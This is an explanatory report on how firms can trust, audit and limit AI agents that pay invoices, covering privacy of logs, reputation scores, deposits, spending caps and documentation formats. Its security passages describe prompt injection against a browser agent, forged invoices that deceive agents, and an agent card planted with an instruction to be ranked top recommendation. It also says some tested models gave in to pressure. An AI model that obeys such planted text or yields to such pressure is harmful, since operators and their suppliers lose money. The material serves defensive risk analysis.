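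| What the log contained | Faulty runs that ended with correct output (of 210) | Runs in which the attacker singled out the customer (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 65 |
| Everything except text that matched patterns for emails, keys and similar identifiers | 140 | 225 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Metadata and comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Everything, with new pseudonyms for each run | 210 | 0 |

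Ordinary redaction (second row) removed useful evidence and still protected privacy poorly. It deleted the names that would have shown the records belonged to the wrong customer, but missed identifiers in other formats. The attacker singled out fewer customers from the full logs than from the redacted ones only because the full logs often named several customers equally clearly. The right customer's identity was visible in all 240 full logs.

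A comparison fact is the result of a check that a trusted program runs before it exports the log, such as whether the records belong to the requested customer. For the invoice agent, a useful one would be "account number matches supplier file: no". An investigator could see that something was wrong without learning the supplier's identity or bank.

The zeros in the table depend on what the attacker knows. When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the number of records each customer had, it singled out the customer in 97 of 240 runs, whichever form the log took. Similarly, someone who knows that the firm's cleaner sends exactly nine invoices a month might find the cleaner in a log without names. Removing certain counts from the logs with comparison facts stopped the attack, and the diagnostic program could still make all its repairs.

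One drawback of comparison facts is that someone must decide in advance which comparisons to record. Xu and colleagues tried a second diagnostic program, written independently of the first. It succeeded in all 42 faulty runs with the full log or with pseudonyms, but in only 39 with comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the log left out a file setting that the program needed. The data was synthetic, and the software that inserted pseudonyms knew the format of every identifier, so real suppliers' emails would probably leak more.

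### Splitting a record among auditors

Huang and colleagues designed their TRUST framework so that strangers can audit an AI system's reasoning without any of them seeing all of it. The framework divides the reasoning into pieces at five levels. For the invoice agent, these might be:

- **Goal:** pay this month's valid invoices.
- **Strategy:** match every invoice to an order.
- **Tactic:** compare the amount and account number with the firm's files.
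- **Step:** conclude that a particular invoice is valid.
- **Operation:** calculate whether €450 is below the €500 limit.

Ordinary software checks the operations, language models judge most of the other pieces, and human experts judge the hardest ones. Each piece has its own encryption key. An auditor receives keys only for the assigned piece and the pieces that piece directly depends on. Auditors vote without seeing each other's votes, and a public blockchain records the verdicts but not the content. Auditors earn money when they agree with the consensus and may lose part of a deposit when they don't.

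The framework is meant to protect privacy in four ways. Auditors see only the pieces assigned to them, and they can't tell which company submitted a piece because the system mixes submissions together. If fewer than a third of the auditors collude, they can't reconstruct the whole record. The public sees only the verdicts. Huang and colleagues explain which parts of the design should provide these protections, but their formal proofs cover voting and payments, not privacy.

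Another limitation is that those proofs limit only the chance that auditors reject valid reasoning. They don't limit the chance that auditors accept a fraudulent payment, which is the error that would worry the firm most.

One of the paper's worked examples also contains a serious mistake. Five people judge a valid piece, and at least four must vote correctly for it to pass. Each person has a 10% chance of being malicious, and honest people make mistakes 30% of the time. The paper puts the chance of passing at about 84.7%. But each vote is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is

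5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

Valid pieces would therefore fail more often than they passed. Adding more people would not fix this, because the framework requires about 66% of votes to be correct, and on average only 63% would be.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when the record is split, auditors who see only pieces are less able to judge whether the whole makes sense, so they may miss an error that spans several pieces. For example, if the agent split a €900 invoice into two payments of €450, two auditors could each approve one half. The framework helps by tracking how the pieces depend on each other, but Huang and colleagues say that a basic trade-off remains.

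The design also mainly protects the trade secrets of the company that built the model. An auditor who receives a piece containing a supplier's account number can still read the number.

### Proving a score without showing the record

An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its agent's score is above 700 without revealing the exact score or the ratings behind it. Perkins and Huang et al. both leave such proofs to future versions of their systems.

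Proofs that a score is above a threshold can reveal more than the operator intends. If a relying party can choose the threshold, it can ask whether a score between 0 and 1000 is above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on. Ten answers are enough to find the exact score. The system should allow only a few fixed thresholds.

A bigger problem is that the proof shows only that someone calculated the score correctly from certain data. If three of the agent's 2,400 payments went to thieves and nobody noticed, the operator can in good faith produce a valid proof of a false score. A dishonest operator can also produce one using ratings from fake clients it controls. The proof may even help hide the fraud, because a relying party that can't see the ratings can't notice that thousands of them arrived on the same day.

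The proof could also show that known clients signed all the ratings, and it would then be as reliable as those clients. The 2011 paper on online auctions proposed zero-knowledge proofs for a similarly limited purpose, to reduce the need to trust the company that runs the reputation system. These proofs don't remove the need to trust the people who write the ratings.

Secure hardware is a less demanding alternative. The firm would load its log into a protected chip, which would run an agreed program and release only a signed answer. *Scaling Trust*, a research proposal from ARIA, a British government funding agency, describes such hardware as practical today but with weaker guarantees than cryptography. Advanced cryptography that computes on private data is still impractical for many uses. ARIA suggests hardware for low-stakes dealings, and cryptography for high-stakes ones where the calculation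 is small or the parties can accept high overhead.

By that standard, hardware would probably be good enough for €500 invoices. The bank would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody had found a way to break into the chip. The chip would also sign a false answer if the log were false.

### Hiding incidents in random noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published number can reveal about any one record. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Adding or removing one incident can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1.

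A registry might publish how many rule violations each agent has committed. One incident changes the count by 1, so a standard method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1 and about 1.4 at ε = 1.

Now suppose one agent has three violations and another has none, and the firm accepts any agent whose published count is below 1.5.

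| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of rejecting the agent with no violations | Chance of accepting the agent with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 11% | 11% |

The published count is hardly more useful than a coin toss at ε = 0.1. It is useful at ε = 1, but it protects people less than it seems to, because the guarantee covers one incident at a time. If a supplier could be involved in up to ten incidents, hiding all of its involvement would take ten times as much noise, which brings the standard deviation back to 14.

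Repeated publication weakens the protection further. If the registry published the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and reduce the noise's standard deviation to 1.4. The guarantee would weaken to ε = 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. A registry must therefore limit how often it publishes. The 2011 auction paper left open how to apply differential privacy when the number of transactions is unlimited or unknown in advance. An agent that pays 20 invoices every working day presents the same problem.

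Noise matters much less for large groups. If 1,000 agents have committed a total of 3,000 violations, noise with a standard deviation of 14 is less than half a percent of the total. Differential privacy therefore works well for estimating how often invoice agents in general break rules, but poorly for choosing an agent, because a bad agent may differ from a good one by only a few rare incidents.

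*Sandi* notes that some reputation systems protect raters by waiting for enough votes before updating a score. A week's delay could be expensive if the agent can pay out €10,000 a day.

### When somebody asks the firm to erase their data

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. The right has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. If a self-employed supplier asked for erasure, the firm could probably keep the invoices that tax law requires, but it would have a weaker case for keeping the agent's notes about the supplier's emails.

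Security experts want logs that nobody can alter, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise delete the evidence. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an entry breaks its link to the next.

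Such logs take little space to store and little time to check. Soei's log holds 42,398 events in 15 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a third of a second. But the check gives the same result whether an attacker deleted evidence of a theft or a firm deleted a supplier's details at the supplier's request.

The firm can partly solve this by encrypting each supplier's details with a separate key and logging only the encrypted version. To erase the details, it destroys the key, which makes the entry unreadable but leaves the chain of hashes intact. This fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, or if an auditor has already saved the readable text. Destroying every copy of a key would be particularly hard in a system like TRUST, which distributes keys among many parties.

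The firm can also redact the entry by replacing the name with a reference number. In Perkins's example, redaction removes the agent's name and score but leaves the action and its exact time. Anyone with the firm's bank statement could match that time to a payment and recover the supplier's name. A hash of the deleted name could also reveal it, because someone with a list of the firm's 40 suppliers could hash each name and look for a match. To prevent this, the firm can add a secret random number to the name before hashing it and later destroy the number. Perkins considers the conflict contained but not solved, and expects some regulators to accept redaction and others to demand full erasure.

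Erasure can also make whitewashing legal. In the Kinetic Trust Protocol, an agent whose history is erased loses its score and in effect leaves the system. A self-employed operator with a bad record could request erasure and then return as a newcomer, though a company could not, because the GDPR protects only people. The registry could keep a note that this person had registered before, but that note would be personal data too.

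### Is lost privacy the price of accountability?

Perkins argues that every trust system takes away some privacy, and that society must decide whether the security is worth it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also calls this tension intrinsic. One concern is that organisations find new uses for records they already have. Perkins gives the example of US Social Security numbers, which became a general means of identification. Similarly, a log the firm kept to assess its agent could be used in the clerk's performance review.

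Huang and colleagues are more optimistic and think privacy and transparency are compatible, but the weaknesses of their framework make it poor evidence for this. ARIA is also optimistic, but worries that making more of the world verifiable for agents could lead to new kinds of surveillance.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues is better evidence for the optimists. It suggests that an operator who knows which question it will need to answer, such as whether an account number matched the file, can record the answer and leave out almost everything else. The pessimists are right that an investigator may need the original emails to understand a failure that nobody foresaw. But the investigator needs only the emails about the suspicious payments, and nobody else needs to read them. How much privacy people lose therefore depends heavily on who can open the record, as well as on what it contains.

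The firm could record the results of a few checks on every payment its agent handles, such as whether the account matched, whether an order existed and whether the clerk approved it. It could encrypt the emails and the agent's reasoning with a separate key for each supplier and quarter, and require the owner and the outside accountant to unlock them together. It could destroy the old keys after six months. The bank would receive only the facts it needs, and the firm would publish nothing.

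Under this plan, if the firm discovered a fraud in the seventh month, it could see that the account number had not matched but could no longer read the email that deceived the agent. It would also lose the difficult cases it needs for testing new models, unless it saved the best ones, with personal details removed, before destroying the keys.

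## Combining trust and constraints to limit losses

When deciding how much authority to give an agent, a firm can first limit how much money the agent could lose or steal, which requires no opinion about the agent. The firm can then use what it knows about the agent and its operator to decide whether to accept that risk.

### How much could go missing before anyone notices

The most an agent can misuse is its daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops it. The invoice agent makes 20 payments a day of up to €500. If the firm notices misuse after two working days, it can lose

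20 × €500 × 2 = €20,000.

This calculation does not include the agent's score. A good score may make misuse less likely, but an agent with a perfect record can lose as much as one with no record.

The firm can reduce its exposure without slowing the agent much. If invoice amounts are spread evenly up to €500, a typical day's payments total €5,000, and the total exceeds €6,500 on only about one day in 100. A daily cap of €6,500 would therefore lower the exposure to €13,000 over the two days it takes to notice misuse. Noticing it after one day would halve that to €6,500.

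Time to detection is the least certain part of the calculation. A clerk would probably notice if every payment went to a stranger's account, but might miss one diverted payment of €500 a day. A thief could take €20,000 this way in 40 working days without reaching the daily cap. If the firm finds out only when its suppliers complain, a month of misuse at the full rate could cost €200,000.

### Whether cheating pays the operator

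If the firm hires its agent from a stranger, the operator might plan to steal the €20,000. Suppose the operator makes a profit of π a month from honest work, and a euro next month is worth δ euros to it today. This discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and is lower if the operator is impatient or expects to leave the business soon. Counting from this month, the operator's honest profits are worth

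π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

An operator that cheats gains *G* this month instead, but loses its later profits and any deposit *D*. Honesty therefore pays if

*G* ≤ π/(1 − δ) + *D*.

Without a deposit, π = €1,000 and δ = 0.95 make the right-hand side €20,000. This equals the firm's exposure, so the operator would have no financial reason to prefer honesty to theft. With the €6,500 daily cap, the operator could steal at most €13,000, so honesty would clearly be more profitable.

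An operator that can return under a new name loses less by cheating. Suppose it would earn €800 a month under the new name, starting next month. Those profits are worth 0.95 × €800/0.05 = €15,200 today, so cheating costs the operator only €4,800, plus the deposit and the price of the new identity. Even with the daily cap, the firm would need a deposit of about €8,200 to make cheating unprofitable.

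| Situation | Largest gain for which honesty pays, without a deposit |
|---|---|
| The operator cannot return | €20,000 |
| A fresh identity earns €800 a month from next month | €4,800 |
| A fresh identity earns nothing for six months, then €1,000 a month | about €6,000 |
| The operator cannot return but has a 50% chance of escaping detection | €10,500 |
| The operator cannot return and is less patient (δ = 0.90) | €10,000 |
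| The operator is closing down this month | €1,000 |

Making newcomers earn less is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe, but long dues are a weak deterrent here. Six months without income would cost the cheater only seven months' profit, including the month of the theft. A deposit is more direct, but it also deters less if the operator expects to escape detection. With a 50% chance of detection, each euro of deposit deters only 50 cents of theft.

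The formula also implies that a cheap operator can be risky. If competition reduces the operator's profit from €1,000 to €500 a month, the threshold falls from €20,000 to €10,000. The relying party rarely knows the operator's profit, so it should stay well below its estimate of the threshold.

### Losses that incentives do not prevent

The formula covers only an operator's deliberate choice to cheat. An honest operator's agent can still misread an invoice or pay it twice. A deposit may encourage the operator to test the agent more carefully and can compensate the firm after an error, but it does not directly prevent errors.

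Putting the operator's future profits and deposit at risk does not deter a thief who takes over the agent, because the thief loses neither. In 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent against prompt injection in 123 cases. According to *Zero Trust alla prova degli AI agent*, an article in the Italian trade publication Cyber Security 360, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without defences and 11.2% with all defences active. If the invoice agent faced one such attack a month at those rates, the defences would lower the chance of at least one success in a year from 96% to 76%. Newer agents may resist attacks better, and forged invoices differ from attacks on a browser.

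An agent may also act against its operator's interests without any outside attacker. The models that Kang and colleagues tested sometimes gave in to pressure. A model that similarly gives in to an insistent supplier may not be considering its operator's deposit.

The limit on exposure still works in all these cases if the agent cannot get around it, which is a strong reason to set the limit before considering anyone's incentives.

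### Six kinds of trust and how to combine them

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways agents on an open network could come to rely on each other, one of which is constraints.

| Kind | What the relying party depends on | Main weakness, according to Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, usually signed by a third party | It may not reflect recent behaviour |
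| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | An agent can prove that it correctly carried out a harmful policy |
| Stake | A deposit the agent can lose | It does not prevent a first or undetected offence |
| Reputation | Ratings and past conduct | Participants can collude or pose as many |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Agents may escape them, and tight limits make agents less useful |

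They conclude that no single kind of mechanism is enough and recommend a hybrid that assumes as little trust as possible. In this hybrid, constraints always apply, credentials establish who the agent is, and high-impact actions also require proofs and deposits. A client can use reputation to decide which agent to try first or how often to run extra checks, but reputation should never replace the basic safeguards.

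The requirements increase across four tiers. T0 covers tasks such as reading public data, for which the agent's own claims and any available credentials are enough. T1 covers small, reversible payments and requires signed instructions, secure records and a small refundable deposit. T2 covers actions with serious consequences and requires strong evidence for each transaction, with deposits or insurance that match the worst-case loss. T3, for life-critical work, adds human control and physical or procedural safeguards.

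A single €500 payment looks like T1, but two days of such payments could cost €20,000, which looks more like T2. Hu and Rong give no amounts, so the firm would have to set the threshold itself. If it chose T2, the deposit or insurance would have to cover the whole €20,000, which is more than the €15,200 needed to deter an operator who can return under a new name and earn €800 a month. The extra €4,800 would help compensate the firm for errors and break-ins, which deterrence does not address.

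The proofs that T2 requires would be less useful to the firm, because they could not show that an invoice was genuine. Hu and Rong recognise a similar gap in AP2, a payment protocol from Google, PayPal and others, in which an agent carries a signed authorisation from its user. The signature proves that the user authorised the payment but not that the agent's reasoning was sound.

Hu and Rong judge protocols on security, privacy, speed and cost, and on resistance to Sybil attacks, collusion and whitewashing. They argue from protocol documents and earlier research, and give no measurements for these criteria. Their argument is enough to support the claim that no single mechanism suffices, because that requires only one plausible failure of each mechanism. It is weak support for the hybrid, whose value depends on how much it costs and how often its parts fail together.

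They also had to judge some protocols by their design because there was little use to study yet. For example, they credit ERC-8004 with combining reputation, proof and deposits, although the registry meant to handle the last two was not yet running in May 2026.

Losing a deposit does not change a model's weights, so the operator is the one who can learn from the loss and improve the agent's prompt or tools. This qualifies one of Hu and Rong's arguments for deposits, in which they suggest that repeated penalties give AI agents an "economic learning signal" that encourages safer behaviour. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek later made the same point about weights when arguing that constraints should replace reputation.

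### Payment limits that rise with a trust score

The most direct way to combine trust with constraints is to base an agent's spending limit on its trust score. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes doing this with five levels. Like Sharif's agent passport, the proposal is only a vendor's draft.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum time before promotion |
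|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Highest level |

The basic score is the average of five components: whether someone has verified the agent's code, its success rate, the consistency of its behaviour, its time in operation, and its record of anomalies. Each successful payment adds a half-point bonus, up to a total of 30 points. The invoice agent could earn the full bonus with 60 payments, which takes three working days. With that bonus, an agent that averages only 50 on the five components would reach the 80 points required for L4.

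The waiting periods are therefore the main obstacle to a quick rise. They add up to 51 days, although Sharif says the route to L4 takes more than 60.

These levels fit the invoice agent badly. If a dollar is worth about a euro, L3 is the lowest level that allows a €500 payment, but its daily limit equals the agent's typical daily total, so the agent would exceed it on about half of all days. Each refused payment would also take two points off the agent's bonus, as much as four successful payments add. At L4, the daily limit would be 40 times what the agent normally needs.

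The large step between levels also gives a dishonest operator a reason to wait. Suppose the relying party notices misuse after two days, δ is 0.95, and the operator cannot return after being caught and has no deposit to lose. At L3, the operator could steal $10,000, so honesty pays if its monthly profit is at least $500. At L4, it could steal $400,000, so honesty pays only if its monthly profit is at least $20,000. An operator with a monthly profit of $1,000 would do best to behave well until it reaches L4 and then steal as much as it can.

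Sharif calls this "trust farming", and Hu and Rong call it "reputation milking". Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker could reach L4, but suggests that running a legitimate operation for 60 days might cost more than the fraud would bring in. Over the 51-day minimum, the operation would have to lose almost $4,000 a day to cost as much as an attacker could steal in one day at L4. A legitimate business would more likely make money during that time.

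Sharif's proposal also includes alarms for unusual behaviour, such as a payment more than five times the agent's average or more than ten payments in a minute. A careful thief could avoid triggering either alarm. If the agent's average payment is $250, the thief could make 160 payments of $1,250 at ten a minute and reach the L4 daily limit in 16 minutes.

Two other safeguards in the proposal are more useful. Payments between agents with the same developer earn no bonus, and the developer's agents share a total daily limit. Without a shared limit, a developer with 100 agents at L1 could spend $5,000 a day. Both depend on recognising that the agents have the same developer.

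The firm can remove most of the incentive to farm trust by basing the daily limit on what the job requires. A bad score could lower the limit, but no score could raise it above €6,500. A good score could instead reduce the share of payments that the clerk reviews. A dishonest operator could still benefit from a high score, because fewer reviews might delay detection, so the clerk should keep reviewing a random sample.

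### What happens when a score falls slowly

A scheme that raises authority must also withdraw it when an agent gets worse. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule designed to give authority slowly and take it away quickly. At regular intervals, it calculates

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk,

where trust, stability and risk each lie between 0 and 1. Bands of readiness correspond to six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level after three readings in a row at least 0.05 above its current band. Its authority falls immediately if readiness drops by more than 0.10 between two readings.

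The researchers tested the rule on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. The agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. When the decline was sudden, the rule generally reduced authority in the same interval. A symmetric rule, which needed three readings to move in either direction, took two intervals longer. The first rule also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

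The advantage disappeared when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals. The agent then had more authority than its readiness justified for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals before recovery. The figure was about 10 under the symmetric rule, and 0.8 under the faster rule when the decline was sudden.

Only a single large drop in readiness can reduce an agent's authority, so a gradual decline leaves it unchanged. Suppose an agent starts with a readiness of 0.60, which corresponds to level 3, and loses 0.09 a day for five days. Its readiness is then 0.15, which corresponds to level 0, but it keeps level 3 because no daily drop exceeded 0.10. A better rule would lower authority immediately after a large drop, and also whenever readiness stays below the band for the agent's current level for several readings.

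The experiment shows that a rule can react well to a sudden failure and miss a gradual one. It does not show how often real agents decline slowly, because the histories were synthetic and the levels had no actual permissions attached. A firm that uses a score to control payments should test the rule against both kinds of failure, since a thief may choose to divert only one payment a day.

### When several checks share one weakness

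Combining mechanisms helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose the firm has three checks and each misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their failures are independent, only 1 in 1,000 fraudulent payments (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

Now suppose that all three compare the account number with the same supplier file, and that the thief has already changed the file in 5% of attempts. All three checks fail in those cases. For each check still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attempts. The share of frauds that passes all three is then

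0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%, or 1 in 20.

This is 50 times the rate calculated by multiplication, even though each check is as accurate as before. Adding more checks that read the same file would never bring the rate below 5%.

A privileged bypass has a similar effect. If one administrator's password can switch off all three checks, and thieves obtain it in 1% of attempts, at least 1% of frauds will succeed, which is ten times the 0.1% expected from independent checks.

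Outside observers can also share a weakness. Suppose three observers vote on whether the agent has behaved correctly, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if one dishonest operator secretly controls two of the observers, that operator decides every vote.

A second AI agent may be a weaker check than it seems if it runs on the same model as the first. The firm can measure this by planting forgeries and testing each agent on them separately. Suppose the payment agent and the reviewing agent each accept 30 of 300 forgeries. If their errors were independent, both would accept about three of the same forgeries. If both accept 18 of the same ones, the reviewer catches only 12 of the 30 that the payment agent missed, or 40%, although it catches 90% of forgeries overall. Using a different model may help, but some forgeries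 are harder for every model to recognise.

Gaming a score can also raise any payment limit that depends on it. With a fixed limit, an operator who games the score may get its agent hired, but the firm's exposure stays at €20,000. Under Sharif's levels, the same false score could raise the firm's two-day exposure to $400,000.

More checks also mean more delays for honest suppliers. If one check wrongly holds up 2% of valid invoices, or 8 a month, three such checks with independent errors would hold up about 24. The firm should therefore add a check only if it catches frauds that the others miss.

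Such a check usually needs a different source of information. Calling the supplier before changing any bank details could expose a forged email that had deceived both agents, because the call does not rely on the email, the supplier file or the model.

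## Writing down the known limits

The firm has now accepted several weaknesses. Its cap does not stop a split invoice, its clerk reviews only a sample of payments, and a slow theft could go unnoticed for weeks. If only the owner knows this, a new clerk or the firm's bank may rely on the cap for protection it does not give.

A written record is most useful when it covers one claim at a time. To write one, the firm would:

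1. state a claim about the agent that a test could prove false;
2. list the conditions under which the claim holds;
3. attach the evidence, with its date and the version tested;
4. try to break the claim, and record what got through;
5. estimate the loss that remains;
6. name a responsible person and the events that require a new review.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a similar record for banks. Their Agent Reliability Profile, a draft circulated for comment in September 2026, describes one deployed agent instead of a product, because the same product is riskier with access to live systems than in a read-only test. It identifies the agent by its model version, tools, access rights, hosting and responsible owner, and by the date when all of these applied.

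Every Profile claims that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of independence, in a stated area of work, for stated actions and under stated controls. If the agent goes outside any of these limits, the claim no longer holds.

### An entry for the spending cap

The table shows what an entry for the invoice agent's cap might look like. The version number and test results are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
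|---|---|
| Claim | The bank refuses any payment by the agent above €500 that the clerk has not approved, and any payment that would take the day's total above €6,500. |
| Conditions | The agent can pay only from this account. It cannot use the clerk's login or change the limits. The bank counts payments still in progress. |
| Evidence | On 14 September 2026, the firm had agent version 3.2 submit 40 forbidden payments, some at the same moment as another payment. The bank refused all 40. |
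| Known failures | A €900 invoice goes through as two payments of €450. A payment of up to €500 to a thief's account also goes through. |
| Remaining loss | Up to €13,000 if the firm notices misuse within two working days, which nobody has tested. Up to €130,000 if it takes a month. A thief who diverts one €500 payment a day could take €20,000 in 40 working days. |
| Responsible person | The firm's manager, who can lower the limits or stop the agent |
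| Next review | 14 March 2027, or at once if the agent gains another way to pay, the bank changes its payment software, or a forbidden payment goes through |

A vague entry might read: "Robust spending controls limit financial risk. As with any AI system, errors may occur, and users should monitor activity." This could describe a cap of €500 or €50,000, so no test could prove it false. It also makes nobody responsible for monitoring. With the specific entry, an accountant who thinks two days is optimistic can substitute five and see the possible loss rise to €32,500.

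Because the bank applies a fixed rule, a few tests just above and just below each limit are more informative than hundreds of tests that resemble one another. If each test were a random draw, the 40 refusals would be weak evidence, ruling out only failure rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. If even one of the 40 forbidden payments had gone through, the firm should not have made the claim. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to their Profiles, which are not issued if an agent fails a single safety requirement, however good its average performance.

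The firm needs to test the clerk's approval separately, because a claim in a Profile about how independently an agent works fails if the approval logs show that people approve by reflex. The firm could plant a few €600 payments that have no valid order and see whether the clerk refuses them.

Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between changes that void a Profile, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. A new model could void an entry about how often the agent accepts forged invoices, but it would not affect the claim about the cap. That claim would need a retest if the bank installed new payment software, and it would be void if the agent gained a second way to pay.

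The quality of the evidence determines a Profile's level. At the first level, the operator assembles evidence it already has. At the second, the operator tests the agent in its own environment, as the firm did here. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The firm's bank might accept the second level for a €6,500 daily limit and ask for the third if the firm wanted to raise that limit.

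### What the available formats cover

No widely used format contains everything in this entry, but several contain parts of it.

| Format | What it records | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limitations | The model's developer | People who build on the model | The agent's tools and permissions |
| System card | Tests, risks and limits of a whole system | The system's developer | Customers, researchers and regulators | How a customer has set the system up |
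| A2A agent card | An agent's skills and how to connect to it | The agent's provider | Other agents | Test results and known failures |
| Agent card for auditors | Who owns an agent and what it can reach | The operator, or software that collects the details | Managers, security staff and auditors | Whether the agent makes good decisions |
| Policy card | What an agent may do, may not do and must escalate | The operator | Monitors, agents and auditors | Whether the rules are the right ones |
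| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The developer or operator | Whoever approves that use | Contrary evidence that its author did not look for |
| Register of open problems | Weaknesses that nobody has solved | Researchers or standards groups | Designers and operators | What each weakness could cost a particular firm |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, the earliest cards in the table, in 2019 so that people could judge whether a model suited their purpose. As *Knowledge Cards* (2026) points out, a model card describes the limitations of the system as a whole in ordinary prose. A warning that a model "may misread numbers" gives the firm no idea how often it misreads account numbers, and software cannot check the warning against the agent's permissions.

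System cards cover more of the system around the model than model cards do. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) divide their usual contents into intended use, model and data details, test results, and limitations. They consider the limitations the most useful part, because a customer can respond to a known weakness with an extra control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, while Microsoft and Google put similar information into documents with other names. These documents have no common structure, so a firm choosing between two invoice agents may find no comparable figures.

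Even a thorough system card leaves out the customer's set-up. The developer of an invoice agent cannot know whether a customer's supplier file is accurate or whether the clerk has left a browser logged in to the bank, so the customer has to document its set-up itself.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose giving safety hazards standard identifiers, like the CVE numbers security teams use for software flaws. This would help customers check whether their version includes a particular fix. But the identifiers are meant for flaws that developers have fixed, so they would not help the firm track a weakness that remains.

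### Agent cards that advertise

Several unrelated documents are called "agent cards". The best known is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 so that one agent can find another and give it a task. The provider publishes the card as a small file at a standard web address. Another agent reads it and decides, without human review, whether to use the service.

Version 1.0 of the card has eight required fields, including a name, a description, a version number and a list of skills. It also has six optional fields, including the provider's name, a link to documentation and a digital signature. It has no field for known failures, test results or an expiry date.

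The signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still make untrue claims. For example, a provider can sign a card that says its agent "rejects all forged invoices" without ever having tested the agent on a forgery.

A search of 36.1 million internet domains found 310 valid cards. Two people read each card and classed 282 as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. One card included an instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" when other agents recommend cryptocurrency tools. The readers judged only the wording and did not test the agents, so some of the 282 harmless-looking cards may contain false claims.

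Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen the cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the harmless cards, so using it would shut out many honest providers. The choice of model mattered even more on 260 cards written to contain attacks, where detection rates ranged from 26% to 92% across nine models. A screening model can detect boastful or manipulative wording, but it cannot determine from the card whether a modest claim is true, so the firm would have to test the agent to find out.

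### Agent cards that inform auditors

The other main kind of agent card is for the people who supervise agents inside a company. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) developed a prototype after interviewing ten AI governance specialists and surveying 370 executives. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they recommend that such software generate the cards automatically.

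Their interviewees worried about losing track of how many agents they had. Employees can now build agents without writing code, so the numbers can grow quickly, and some companies have thousands that nobody monitors. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents.

Interviewees also feared that agents would inherit too much access. An agent often runs with the permissions of whoever created it. In a healthcare example, an employee who is allowed to see patients' records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can then get the records through the agent. Similarly, if the firm's owner set up the invoice agent under their own login, the agent might be able to read the payroll, and so might the clerk who uses it.

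Another fear was about chains of agents, in which a company's agent may contact a supplier's agent, which contacts a third that the company has never approved. If something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible or who can stop it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, one participant likewise wanted a log of the order in which agents had interacted, to work out why something happened.

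Interviewees wanted an inventory of agents first, and then a card for each. The card would list the agent's owner and developer, its inputs and outputs, its level of independence, and the tools and other agents it connects to. It would also include a risk assessment and evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. For the invoice agent, this evidence could be a list of its permissions and the task that requires each one. A permission to edit bank details would stand out because paying an invoice does not require it.

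In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on forbidden actions as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The paper also reports that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but this figure excludes those who rated it critical, so it does not show that executives value human oversight less. The survey measured what executives want, not whether cards prevent losses.

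The fields that Elsayed and Jones describe would help the firm find and stop an agent. They would help less in deciding how much money to entrust to it, because they do not specifically include known failures or the loss that remains.

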